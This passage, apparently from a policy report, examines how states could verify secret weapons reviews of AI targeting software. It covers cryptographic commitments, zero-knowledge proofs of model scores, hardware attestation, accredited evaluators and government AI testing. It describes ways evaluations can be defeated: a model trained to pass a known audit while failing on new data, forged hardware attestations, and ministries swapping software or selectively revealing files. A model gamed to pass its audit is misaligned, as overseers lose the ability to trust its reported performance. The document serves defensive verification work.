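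States would also have to agree to these inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection, but no treaty gives anyone the right to inspect a weapons review. American and Russian scientists built a working information barrier for plutonium, but their governments didn't use it. Close allies might try a test for targeting software first, as Britain and Norway did with their imaginary bomb. They could find faults in the equipment while mistakes would do little harm, though a green light from the machine would persuade a rival only if the rival had helped to build it.

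## Cryptographic proof about a secret evaluation

A ministry that knows inspectors are coming could rewrite its trial logs before they arrive. To let inspectors rule this out, it can publish a cryptographic commitment for each file as soon as the file is complete, which takes little effort and requires no treaty. A commitment is a short code that keeps the file secret but lets anyone who reads the file later detect a change.

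### How a commitment works

The code comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file, from a single sentence to a whole AI model, into a short string called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a SHA-256 hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash.

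For a weapons review, the ministry would take these steps:

1. Freeze four files: the model, the test protocol with its pass mark, the results and the legal opinion. Each file gets its own commitment when it is ready.
2. Attach a different long random number to each file.
3. Hash each file together with its random number. The resulting hash is the commitment.
4. Publish the commitments before fielding the weapon, or deposit them with bodies that outsiders trust.
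5. Keep the exact files and random numbers in a secret archive.
6. If a court, auditor or inspector later needs a file, hand over the file and its random number. The reader hashes them and compares the result with the published commitment.

A commitment must be "binding", so the ministry can't later substitute a different file, and "hiding", so the published code reveals nothing about the file (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, 2026). The hash function makes the commitment binding, but it can't hide a file that somebody could guess.

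Suppose the results file contains only the sentence "Wrongful attacks: 4 of 3,000". An enemy who knows the format could hash all 3,001 possible versions in under a second and see which one matches. If the ministry attaches a random number of 256 binary digits, the enemy would also have to guess that number from about 10^77 possibilities. The model needs a random number too, because an enemy could identify an unmodified public model by hashing every public model.

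Each file needs its own random number because opening a file reveals the number. If all four files shared one, opening the test protocol would let an enemy check guesses about the results against their published hash. Rivals who distrust each other's cryptographers could publish two hashes of every file, each made with a function chosen by a different side, so that a cheat would have to break both functions.

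Arms-control researchers have proposed the same technique for nuclear declarations. Philippe et al. suggest that a country such as North Korea could commit to a detailed secret declaration at the start and open it to inspectors in stages. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* adds that states could commit to their records before they agree on how to verify them. A defence ministry could likewise commit to its records now, so that those from 2026 are available if states agree on inspections ten years later.

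### What a timestamp adds

Without a timestamp, a ministry could write a legal opinion after an accident and claim to have had it all along. A timestamp shows that the file existed by a particular day. It should come from outside the ministry, because the ministry controls the clocks on its own computers. The ministry could print its cryptographic commitments in the official gazette and send copies to parliament, an ally and even a rival.

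A timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain date. To show that the file is not older than claimed, the ministry can include in it something nobody could have predicted, such as the closing share prices from the claimed date. For example, if Tuesday's prices determine which test encounters the evaluators use, nobody could have tuned a model frozen on Monday to that selection.

The ministry can protect a sequence of trials by including the hash of each log entry in the next one. Changing or deleting an entry then changes every later hash. If the ministry deposits the latest hash with an outside party every evening, it can't quietly remove a bad trial a month later.

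Staff should log the start of each trial before they know the outcome. Otherwise they could leave out trials whose results they dislike. An abandoned trial then leaves an entry without a result, and an auditor can ask what happened. Cryptography can't reveal a trial that staff never logged, so the auditor might want to compare the log with fuel, ammunition or computing records.

A commitment is weak evidence on its own, because a careless state can hash a bad file as easily as a good one. It mainly helps by making a later audit more convincing. In the first section's hypothetical audit, which 90 of 100 careful states and 20 of 100 careless ones would pass, a pass raised an outsider's confidence that a state was careful from 50% to about 82%. If, without a commitment, another 40 careless states could pass by repairing their files beforehand, a pass would raise that confidence only to 60%.

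### Opening some files and not others

A review may include thousands of trial logs, but the ministry can commit to all of them by publishing one hash. It hashes each file, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the process until only one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To open one of 4,096 files while keeping the rest secret, the ministry supplies the log, its random number and 12 other hashes (2^12 is 4,096). The reader combines them and should get the published hash.

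The ministry could exploit this by committing to two legal opinions, one that bans the weapon's use in fog and one that allows it. After an accident, it could reveal whichever one helped its case, and that opinion would match a genuine, correctly dated commitment. A developer could similarly commit to 20 models and mention only the one that passed.

A public register would make this harder. It would give each weapon a number, list one current legal opinion for each software version, and record how many files belong to each version. The challenger, not the ministry, should choose which files to open. If the ministry refuses to open a file, or claims to have lost the random number needed to open it, outsiders should treat the check as failed. They would still need a court order, law or treaty to force the ministry to open anything, because a commitment gives nobody a right to read the file.

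The register itself could reveal how many weapons a state is developing and how quickly. The ministry could reduce this risk by adding entries only on fixed dates and including some blank files, which it could later open to show that they were blank.

### A challenge after an accident

Here is how this might work for the armed vehicle in Buchan's example. The dates and results are hypothetical.

| Date | Event |
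|---|---|
| 1 March | Ministry freezes version 4 of the software and publishes a commitment to it |
| 3 March | Ministry commits to a pass mark of at most ten wrongful attacks in 3,000 simulated encounters; an outside evaluator then draws the encounters |
| 20 March | Ministry commits to the results, which record four wrongful attacks |
| 2 April | Ministry commits to the legal opinion, with the conditions of use as a separate file |
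| 1 May | Army fields the vehicle |
| 9 November | Vehicle kills three villagers in fog |

The ministry says the lawyers had banned use in fog and the soldiers ignored them. The villagers' families suspect that the ministry added the ban after the deaths. A judge orders the ministry to open the conditions file, which it can do without showing anyone in court the error rates. The court's expert hashes the file with its random number, and the result matches the commitment published on 2 April, which shows that the ban existed seven months before the attack.

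The expert then copies the software from the vehicle and hashes it with the random number for version 4. The hashes don't match. The ministry admits that it installed version 5 in September, and the register contains no entry for that version. The court now knows that the March results were for different software, but not whether version 5 was more dangerous.

### Proving a score without showing the model

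Opening a file works when both sides trust the same person to read it. But a rival may not accept the ministry's judge, and the ministry won't let the rival read its model. The ministry could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, the technique that inspired the warhead comparison. The proof would show that the committed model made at most ten wrongful attacks in the committed tests, without revealing the model, the tests or the exact score.

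In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the basic idea on several real models. They proved that models with fixed, private weights (the numbers a model learns in training) reached a stated performance on public test data. A weapons review would usually have to hide the test data as well.

The ministry would first run the tests and commit to every intermediate step of the calculation. The proof software then expresses the rules of the calculation as equations between polynomials. If every step is correct, the two sides of each equation are the same polynomial, but a wrong step makes them differ. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once, so checking the two sides at a random point from an enormous range will almost certainly expose an error.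 Extra random numbers mask the secret values.

In many systems, the ministry's computer picks the random points by hashing its own commitments, which makes the points practically impossible to manipulate. No inspector has to be present, and the finished proof is a file anyone can check. Unlike the warhead test, the proof can therefore persuade parliaments and other countries that took no part.

A cryptographic proof of a test result is only as informative as the test. Luck and colleagues showed that a developer who knows the audit data in advance can design training data that produces a misleading model. Their example model scored over 99% on the audit and under 30% on new data of the same kind. The cryptography still worked correctly, because the model did get that audit score. Six of the nine recent certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

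They recommend testing the model on data that is independent of both the model and its training data, so the ministry should commit to the model before seeing the tests. Two rivals could draw the tests from an agreed pool by each committing to a secret random number. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which tests are selected. Neither side can steer the result if the other's number was random, and a side that refuses to reveal its number fails the test. The inspectors should also add encounters that the ministry has never seen, because a determined developer could tune the model to the whole pool.

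### What the proofs cost

In September 2026, *Beyond Training* rated zero-knowledge proofs of AI outputs as "Requires R&D" and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves a committed language model produced a particular reply.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. One Nvidia H100, an AI data-centre chip, proved about 110 tokens (word fragments) per second. Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes and checking each proof takes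 about 17 seconds, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

At that speed, one chip would take about eight hours to prove a test of 3,000 encounters, each described in 1,024 tokens. Checking the proofs one after another would take about 14 hours on an ordinary processor, which is practical for a weapons programme. But FlashProve hides only the model. The person checking the replies knows each prompt and answer, and could learn from 3,000 of them which encounters the software misjudges. The ministry would need a further layer of proof that revealed only whether the total score met the pass mark.

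Another system, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), proved a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion weights for about 6.4 cents, so 3,000 encounters of that length would cost about $190. However, its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model. They would suit an auditor who is already allowed to see the model.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference (2026)* describes a protocol that checks only a sample path through the network. The protocol is far faster than zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system, but each proof includes some of the model's weights. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) also checks a random sample of the calculation but aims to keep the weights secret.

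| System | What it proved | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 1,024 tokens, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds each, in batches | Yes |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds | No |
| zkLLM | One run, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sample-path protocol | Part of one run, 7 billion weights | Milliseconds | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Sampled parts of one response, 0.6 billion weights | 450 seconds | Designed to |

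Without a graphics chip, proving the output of even a small model is slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM (2026)* reports 526 seconds to prove a 16-token run of GPT-2 Large, an old language model, on an ordinary processor. Nearly all these figures are for models that read text. Researchers have also proved outputs of image-recognition networks, but a ministry would have to build and measure a system for its own targeting software.

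These proofs also need exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI models usually run on rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the equipment. Most systems therefore apply the proof to an integer copy of the model, which can behave differently from the original. Solberg found that the copy's first choice for the next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. Many of the differences may be harmless in a chatbot, but in targeting software one could change "hold" to "attack". The safest course is to test and review the integer copy, then install that same copy on the weapon.

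Song avoids the copy by checking the original model within a tolerance for rounding. By default, a cheater could corrupt just under half of the computing work and still pass. Reducing that limit to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. The default may be adequate for catching a company that secretly uses a cheaper model for every reply, but it is much too lax for a weapon, where one altered decision could kill someone.

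The proof software may also contain mistakes. Anthropic published machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec reports that the team won't promise that its paper, the formal protocol and the running program all match. Rivals should each write their own program for checking proofs, so that a single hidden bug does not affect both sides.

### Secure hardware

A ministry can avoid most of this computation by using a processor with a protected area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program loads, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that originates with the manufacturer. This signed report, called an attestation, shows outsiders which program ran. They have to trust the manufacturer and the chip, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics and correct software.

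*Attestable Audits (2025)* proposes using such hardware for private evaluations. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the tests, and the hardware runs the tests and signs the results for a public registry. The model can run in its normal form, so it doesn't need an integer copy.

But these protections are not reliable against a capable state. In 2026, researchers forged attestations on commercial hardware from two manufacturers, and one of the attacks needed only software (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026; *Mior*, 2026). SecurityWeek reports that another attack, by someone with physical access to the machine, undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. A defence ministry would own the machine and have plenty of time and expert engineers. Even a genuine attestation doesn't establish which machine an outsider is talking to (SC Media, *Confidential computing's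 remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026).

An attested result might satisfy an ally, but a rival would want to help choose the chips, build the machine and keep it under joint seal. *Verification for International AI Governance (2025)*, an Oxford report, examines ways for states to verify hardware and code together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* says secure hardware could be very useful for such agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* warns that researchers can't do all the necessary work in parallel, so they need to start early.

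### What cryptography leaves unproved

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* argues that AI lacks anything like the physical measurements that let experts check compliance with nuclear treaties. Cryptography partly fills this gap, because experts from rival countries can check the same proof and agree on whether a calculation was correct. They can still disagree about whether the calculation predicts how the weapon would behave in war.

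| Question | Can cryptography answer it? | What else an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did this file exist by this date? | Yes, with an outside timestamp | Nothing more |
| Did this model reach this score on these tests? | Yes, with a zero-knowledge proof | Proof software that works correctly |
| Did the testers label civilians correctly? | No | Someone to check a sample |
| Were the tests realistic? | No | An expert who can see them |
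| Did a live trial happen as recorded? | No | Witnesses or independent sensors |
| Was the legal reasoning sound? | No | A lawyer who can read the opinion |
| Do the forces use the same software? | Only with a further check | Access to weapons in service |

A cleared auditor may not need a zero-knowledge proof, because the auditor can open the commitments, confirm that the model and tests are the original ones, and rerun the tests. The auditor can also look for missing tests and bad labels, which a valid proof alone would not reveal.

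### Checking the software in the field

A commitment would simplify random checks on weapons in service. A jointly built computer could hash a vehicle's software with the random number used in the commitment to the reviewed version, and show only whether the result matched that commitment. This would catch an unannounced update, but a dishonest state could store the approved program on the vehicle for inspections and run a different one in combat.

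Records from real attacks would help to detect that. Altmann argued in Lawfare in 2024 that secure records could help prove that humans had controlled attacks by armed uncrewed vehicles. An expert could also use such records to check the software, by running the committed version on the vehicle's recorded camera images and seeing whether it reached the same decision as the vehicle. A different decision would suggest that the vehicle had run other software, provided the expert had ruled out differences in rounding.

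Hardware might eventually prevent unapproved copies of a model from running. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard intended to release a model only to approved machines. The standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

Every update changes the hash, even a harmless security patch, so the register should record each new version and whether the ministry reviewed it again or judged the change immaterial. Zero-knowledge proofs require more elaborate commitments, which take longer to compute than a simple hash. *zkLLMPoT (2026)* reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about 15 minutes for a model with seven billion. Even if each new proof took several hours, a ministry could keep up with monthly updates.

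A force that changes its software every day in wartime probably couldn't finish the tests and proofs in time. It could still publish a hash of each version within minutes and test the versions later. Auditors could then establish which versions the force had used before anyone tested them.

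## Accredited evaluators and confidential peer review

Cryptography can prove that a targeting model reached a certain score on a set of tests, but someone still has to judge whether the tests were realistic. Makers of secure computer chips face a similar problem. A bank wants to know that thieves can't extract the keys from its payment cards, but the chip's manufacturer won't publish a design that thieves could study. So it pays a licensed laboratory to examine the chip in private, and a certifier vouches for the laboratory's work.

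### How Common Criteria works

Common Criteria is an international standard for these evaluations. The manufacturer first writes a "security target", which sets out what the product protects, against which threats and under what conditions. The laboratory studies the design, tests the product and tries to break into it. The certifier, usually a government body, checks the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate.

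| Document | Author | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Security target | Manufacturer | The public, sometimes in a shortened version |
| Evaluation technical report | Laboratory | The certifier and others with permission |
| Certification report | Certifier | The public |
| Certificate | Certifier | The public |

The bank does not normally see the technical report. It relies on the certifier, which has read the report and can act against a careless laboratory. The certificate covers only one version of the product, used in the way the documents describe.

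A weapons evaluation could follow the same pattern. A ministry would publish what a system is for, a licensed laboratory would run the trials and write a secret report, and a certifier would publish a short summary. Some defence organisations already do similar work for computer products. Sweden's certifier, CSEC, is part of its defence procurement agency.

About 30 countries recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, but not at every level. There are seven levels, and the higher ones require deeper evaluation. Members recognise certificates up to level 2, or up to level 4 if the product meets a shared set of requirements written by an international technical group, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. Without those shared requirements, a level 5 certificate counts abroad as level 2. Members can also decline to recognise a certificate if the product will protect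 classified information.

States therefore rely least on foreign evaluators when the stakes are highest. Closer partners, such as members of the European Union's newer scheme based on the same standard, recognise deeper evaluations. CSEC has published procedures for running the two schemes side by side. Allies might also start with simple weapons evaluations and agree on common tests before trying to recognise harder evaluations.

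### What a certificate can miss

In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate. The requirements it met assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed" group of users, an assumption that didn't hold on the internet. The certificate was accurate, but it didn't cover protection from hostile users, which mattered more to most customers. A certificate for targeting software could be equally unhelpful if the laboratory assumed that the enemy would never try to deceive the software.

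Laboratories can also miss a serious flaw. In 2024 Thomas Roche, a researcher at the French security company NinjaLab, reported a weakness in Infineon chips. Someone with physical access to a device and the right equipment could extract its secret key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was about 0.02%. Either the laboratories' chance of finding it was much lower than 10%, or they shared a blind spot.

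Roche could find the flaw because anyone can buy a security key and attack it. Nobody outside government can do that with a secret targeting model, so a weapons certifier would have to invite researchers with clearance to attack it.

### How governments test commercial AI models

Governments have recently gained experience testing AI systems they do not own. In 2025 the main testers were the UK's AI Security Institute and a small centre in the US Commerce Department, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic gave both early access to models under voluntary agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the American agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all the leading companies.

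Outsiders learned about some of the results anyway. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together could let an attacker take control of a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. This disclosure is better evidence than an assurance that the product was safe, though the company chose what to disclose.

In December 2025, the British institute published trends from its tests of more than 30 models without naming them. A weapons evaluator could do the same, for example by reporting how many systems failed in bad weather. If it had tested only three systems, an enemy might guess which one had failed, so a small state would have to combine several years of results.

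CAISI also published a detailed and unflattering evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. CAISI had fewer secrets to protect in this case because anyone could already download the models. But a government can't expect foreigners to find its reports impartial if they cover foreign products in more detail than domestic ones.

American testers gained wider access to AI models in May 2026, when CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allowed testing in classified facilities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Companies often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards so testers could see what the models could do.

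This is a useful precedent for weapons, because commercial secrecy evidently doesn't prevent a developer from giving an evaluator a version it would never sell. But the evaluator must then protect that version, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

Outsiders learned less about what AI models could do as government testers gained more access to them. In June the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The same month, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called for secret tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Companies could volunteer to give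 the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, but the order expressly created no licensing power.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework for these tests in August but had not released it by 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents about it, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. Outsiders could see neither the test results nor the framework. Common Criteria also keeps its technical reports secret, but anyone can read the standard that the laboratories apply.

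### Who the testers answer to

Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to fall within the scheme, and the NSA helps set the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch its mistakes. It proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on AI companies for money.

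Lincoln Laboratory would be a good evaluator for commercial models but a weaker one for weapons. It is independent of OpenAI, but it depends heavily on the Pentagon, which would own the weapon. A laboratory that evaluates weapons would need a budget that the defence ministry couldn't cut after an unwelcome report.

The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by companies or by assessors those companies select. This is a little exaggerated, given CAISI's 40 evaluations, but an outsider who can't read those evaluations is in much the same position as if they didn't exist.

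CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has become less independent. It has had no permanent head since its last director resigned. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there.

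Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being close to the president will bring the centre more money. Both could happen, but the risk of softened findings matters more to outsiders, because a larger budget doesn't make a report more believable if the White House can rewrite it.

The British institute instead had trouble getting access to new models. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The administration had reversed this request by 11 October, according to *US reverses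 course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The institute could not use its expertise while it lacked the model. A British lawyer reviewing a weapon that runs on an American model could face the same difficulty. A contract with the developer might not be enough, so the ministry should also get the American government's consent before it buys the weapon.

### Peer review in the nuclear industry

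Operators of nuclear power plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Experienced staff from other plants visit a member's plant for two or three weeks, watch people work, and compare what they see with the members' shared standards. They give the plant a confidential report on its strengths and weaknesses, and later return to check on progress. WANO aims to review each plant at least once every four years.

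Secrecy encourages staff to admit problems, and the visitors know the work well enough to notice what an ordinary auditor might miss. The operators also have a strong common interest in safety, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

But private criticism doesn't always work, and at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania it worked much better after the US regulator had closed the plant. INPO, the American operators' association, had already criticised the plant repeatedly. The regulator shut it in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's directors, blaming senior management, and the company's chairman and president soon left, as the political scientist Joseph Rees recounted in a 1994 book on the industry.

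The IAEA runs similar reviews when a government requests them. The team's report is restricted at first but normally becomes public after 90 days unless the government objects. This rule suits confidential reviews because it gives the government time to remove secrets, and journalists can ask about a decision to withhold the report.

Peer review did not prevent the Fukushima disaster in 2011. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) had concentrated on how people ran their plants and less on whether the design could survive a very large tsunami. It later widened its reviews to include emergency preparations and parts of plant design. Reviewers of military AI could make a similar mistake if they checked how carefully the lawyers worked but not whether the simulated civilians behaved like real ones.

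A team of lawyers and test engineers from several allied ministries could spend two weeks with another country's weapons-review authority, read a random sample of files and interview the people who ran the trials. The visit would probably improve the authority's reviews even if the team's report stayed private. To persuade outsiders, the host would also have to let the team publish its main conclusions.

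Rival states would have less reason to cooperate than nuclear operators do. Nuclear operators all suffer from one another's accidents, but a state might gain from finding a weakness in a rival's weapon, or from the scandal when that weapon kills civilians.

### Private criticism from the ICRC

The ICRC depends on confidentiality for a different reason. Its delegates visit prisoners and enter places where armed forces might not admit a critic who planned to publish everything. They normally raise violations of the law privately with the authorities and keep public condemnation in reserve.

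The organisation sets four conditions for condemning a government or armed group publicly:

- the violations are major, and are repeated or likely to be
- its delegates have seen them, or reliable sources have established them
- private approaches have failed
- publicity would serve the people affected.

The International Committee of the Red Cross used its right to speak publicly in June 2007, when it condemned Myanmar's government for abuses against civilians and detainees, including forcing prisoners to carry supplies for the army. It also reserves the right to publish a whole report if a government releases only selected parts. A weapons evaluator should have the same right, because a ministry might otherwise quote only the praise for its trials.

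The likelihood test shows why the ICRC's silence doesn't amount to approval. Suppose a confidential evaluator would never publicly condemn a careful state but would condemn 60% of careless ones. If it visits a state and stays silent, an outsider who began with even odds can be about 71% confident that the state is careful. If the evaluator would condemn only 5% of careless states, that confidence rises to just 51%.

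The ICRC designed its method to protect people rather than to inform outsiders. An evaluator whose purpose is to reassure outsiders would need a lower threshold for speaking publicly, which it could agree with the state in advance. For example, it might announce after one year that a ministry had refused to supply trial logs, without describing the weapon. The ICRC might not want this job, since people could take its involvement as approval of the weapon.

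### Whether allies could recognise each other's reviews

The UK conducts its own review even if it buys a weapon that another country has already reviewed. The Ministry of Defence says this is because states have different legal obligations and may interpret or apply the same obligation differently.

States have different treaty obligations, so their legal reviews of the same weapon can reach different results. The UK, for instance, has joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions and the United States hasn't, so an American lawyer could approve a weapon that a British lawyer must reject. A state's obligations can also change, as Finland's did when it left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in January 2026. AI could widen these differences because its many military uses can also involve the law of the sea and space law, as Goussac and Liivoja observe in their 2025 Lieber Institute article.

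A lawyer can reject a foreign legal opinion and still use the foreign test results. If an American vehicle wrongly fired in four of 3,000 simulated encounters, that result doesn't depend on which treaties the UK has signed. British reviewers would still need to check how the Americans counted errors and whether the simulated settings resembled the places where British troops would use the vehicle.

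Allies could therefore divide the work as follows:

| Part of the review | Could an ally rely on it? |
|---|---|
| Record of which version the testers used | Yes, if the ally can check it against its own copy |
| Trial results | Yes, for the same version and similar conditions |
| Pass mark | Only if the ally accepts the same level of risk |
| Conditions of use | As a starting point, since its forces may operate differently |
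| Legal conclusion | No, it must reach its own |

This would save money and could improve the evidence, because two countries could run different trials and exchange the results. But they would have to avoid counting the same trial twice. If five allies approved a weapon after reading the same American report, an outsider should not treat their approvals as five independent tests.

Allied reviewers could also examine one another's methods without recognising any legal conclusion. Britain already has some of the contacts this would require. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, British reviewing lawyers maintain links with allied lawyers, and the British services have set up some exchange posts with their counterparts abroad. If the host agreed, an exchange officer might be able to report whether the host's lawyers received the results of failed trials.

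Allies won't always review each other's weapons rigorously. One may hope to sell the weapon to the other, and neither will want to embarrass a partner whose troops fight beside its own. A panel would be more convincing if it included a country that is neither buying nor selling the weapon.

### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor triggered it.

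The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets qualified employees of manufacturers do some of the certification work. This makes sense up to a point, because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. But an international panel of regulators reported in October 2019 that Boeing's unit for these tasks had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had only about 45.

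During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal surface on the tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but didn't fully reflect this in the safety documents it gave the FAA. The agency's experts therefore didn't fully understand how much more powerful the software had become. Reviewers of a targeting model could be left similarly uninformed if its developer described a major retraining as a minor update.

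A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that Boeing had an earlier warning from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly and considered the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the session, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA.

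In a 2016 internal survey of those employees, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Many of them may have done excellent work, but a regulator shouldn't have to depend on employees defying the company that pays them.

The case also shows the risk of recognizing another country's evaluations. Other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's certificate, so its mistakes affected them too. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did, and the European regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again. Countries that rely on one another's evaluations need to keep enough experts of their own to judge when an evaluation should be rejected.

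### Who pays, who chooses and what follows a failure

| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Usually the manufacturer | Manufacturer, from licensed laboratories | No certificate, often with no public notice |
| Government tests of AI models | Mainly governments | Government, though companies can usually decline | Usually the company decides what to do |
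| WANO reviews | Member operators | WANO | Private criticism and a return visit |
| IAEA reviews | IAEA and host state | IAEA, at the state's request | Recommendations, usually public |
| ICRC dialogue | Mostly governments, through donations | ICRC | Private criticism, then possibly public condemnation |
| Delegated work on the 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing, under FAA rules | FAA could withhold approval or ground the plane |

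Letting developers choose the laboratory is a bigger problem than having them pay for the evaluation. If they can choose, they may look for a lenient laboratory, or keep trying laboratories until one passes them. To avoid this, a ministry could charge every developer a fixed fee and assign laboratories at random.

With the pass rates from the earlier audit example, 90% for careful developers and 20% for careless ones, a single pass raises an outsider's confidence that a developer is careful to about 82%. If developers can try five laboratories that judge independently, and reveal only a pass, nearly all careful developers will get one, but so will about 67% of careless ones. A pass would then raise the outsider's confidence to only about 60%.

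A certifier can prevent this by registering each evaluation before it starts and publishing how many attempts a system needed. If that number is too sensitive to publish, the certifier can at least refuse a certificate until it has seen every earlier report.

The consequences of failure also need to be clear in advance. Although the American order on AI testing creates no licensing power, the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such an ad hoc order can stop a dangerous product, but companies can't tell beforehand which results will trigger one, and outsiders can't tell whether officials would treat another company the same way.

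Even if a weapons certifier could not stop a minister from fielding a system, it could refuse a certificate and publish the refusal under a code number, or withdraw a certificate when the developer changes the software without permission. If the minister fielded the system anyway, an auditor or parliamentary committee could ask why it had no certificate.

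## What evaluators can disclose, item by item

A certifier who summarises a secret evaluation has to choose which facts to publish. Drug companies provide a useful model because they keep a drug's recipe secret but publish the trial protocol, the statistical plan and the data on side effects. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a similar separation for AI research, so that researchers can share the evidence for a claim without sharing a dangerous capability.

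A defence ministry could follow this rule for most of a weapons review. It works badly for the weapon's equivalent of side effects, because an enemy, unlike a disease, can read the trial results and adapt to them.

For each item in a review file, the table lists which of the four claims the item supports, what a rival could learn from the full details, and the safest form of disclosure that would still help an outsider.

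| Item | Claim it supports | What a rival could learn | Safest useful form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and date | Review took place | That the weapon exists, and roughly when it will enter service | Date and software version; only a number if the weapon is secret |
| Reviewers' qualifications | Competence and independence | Whom to bribe or threaten | Professions, experience and reporting lines, without names |
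| Legal questions asked | Competence | At most, the intended targets | Full list |
| Test method | Adequate test record | Which tricks the testers tried | Protocol and pass mark, without the scenarios |
| Number and range of trials | Adequate test record | Which conditions nobody tested | Number of trials; share of a standard list of conditions |
| Error rates | Adequate test record | How likely its forces are to survive an attack | Whether wrongful attacks stayed within the pass mark |
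| Failure conditions | Adequate test record | How to defeat or misdirect the weapon | Cleared readers now, the public later |
| Limits on use | Conclusion obeyed | When and where its forces are safe | Limits that outsiders can check and enemies can't easily exploit |
| Dissent | Independence | Which problem worried the reviewers | Yearly total, by broad subject |
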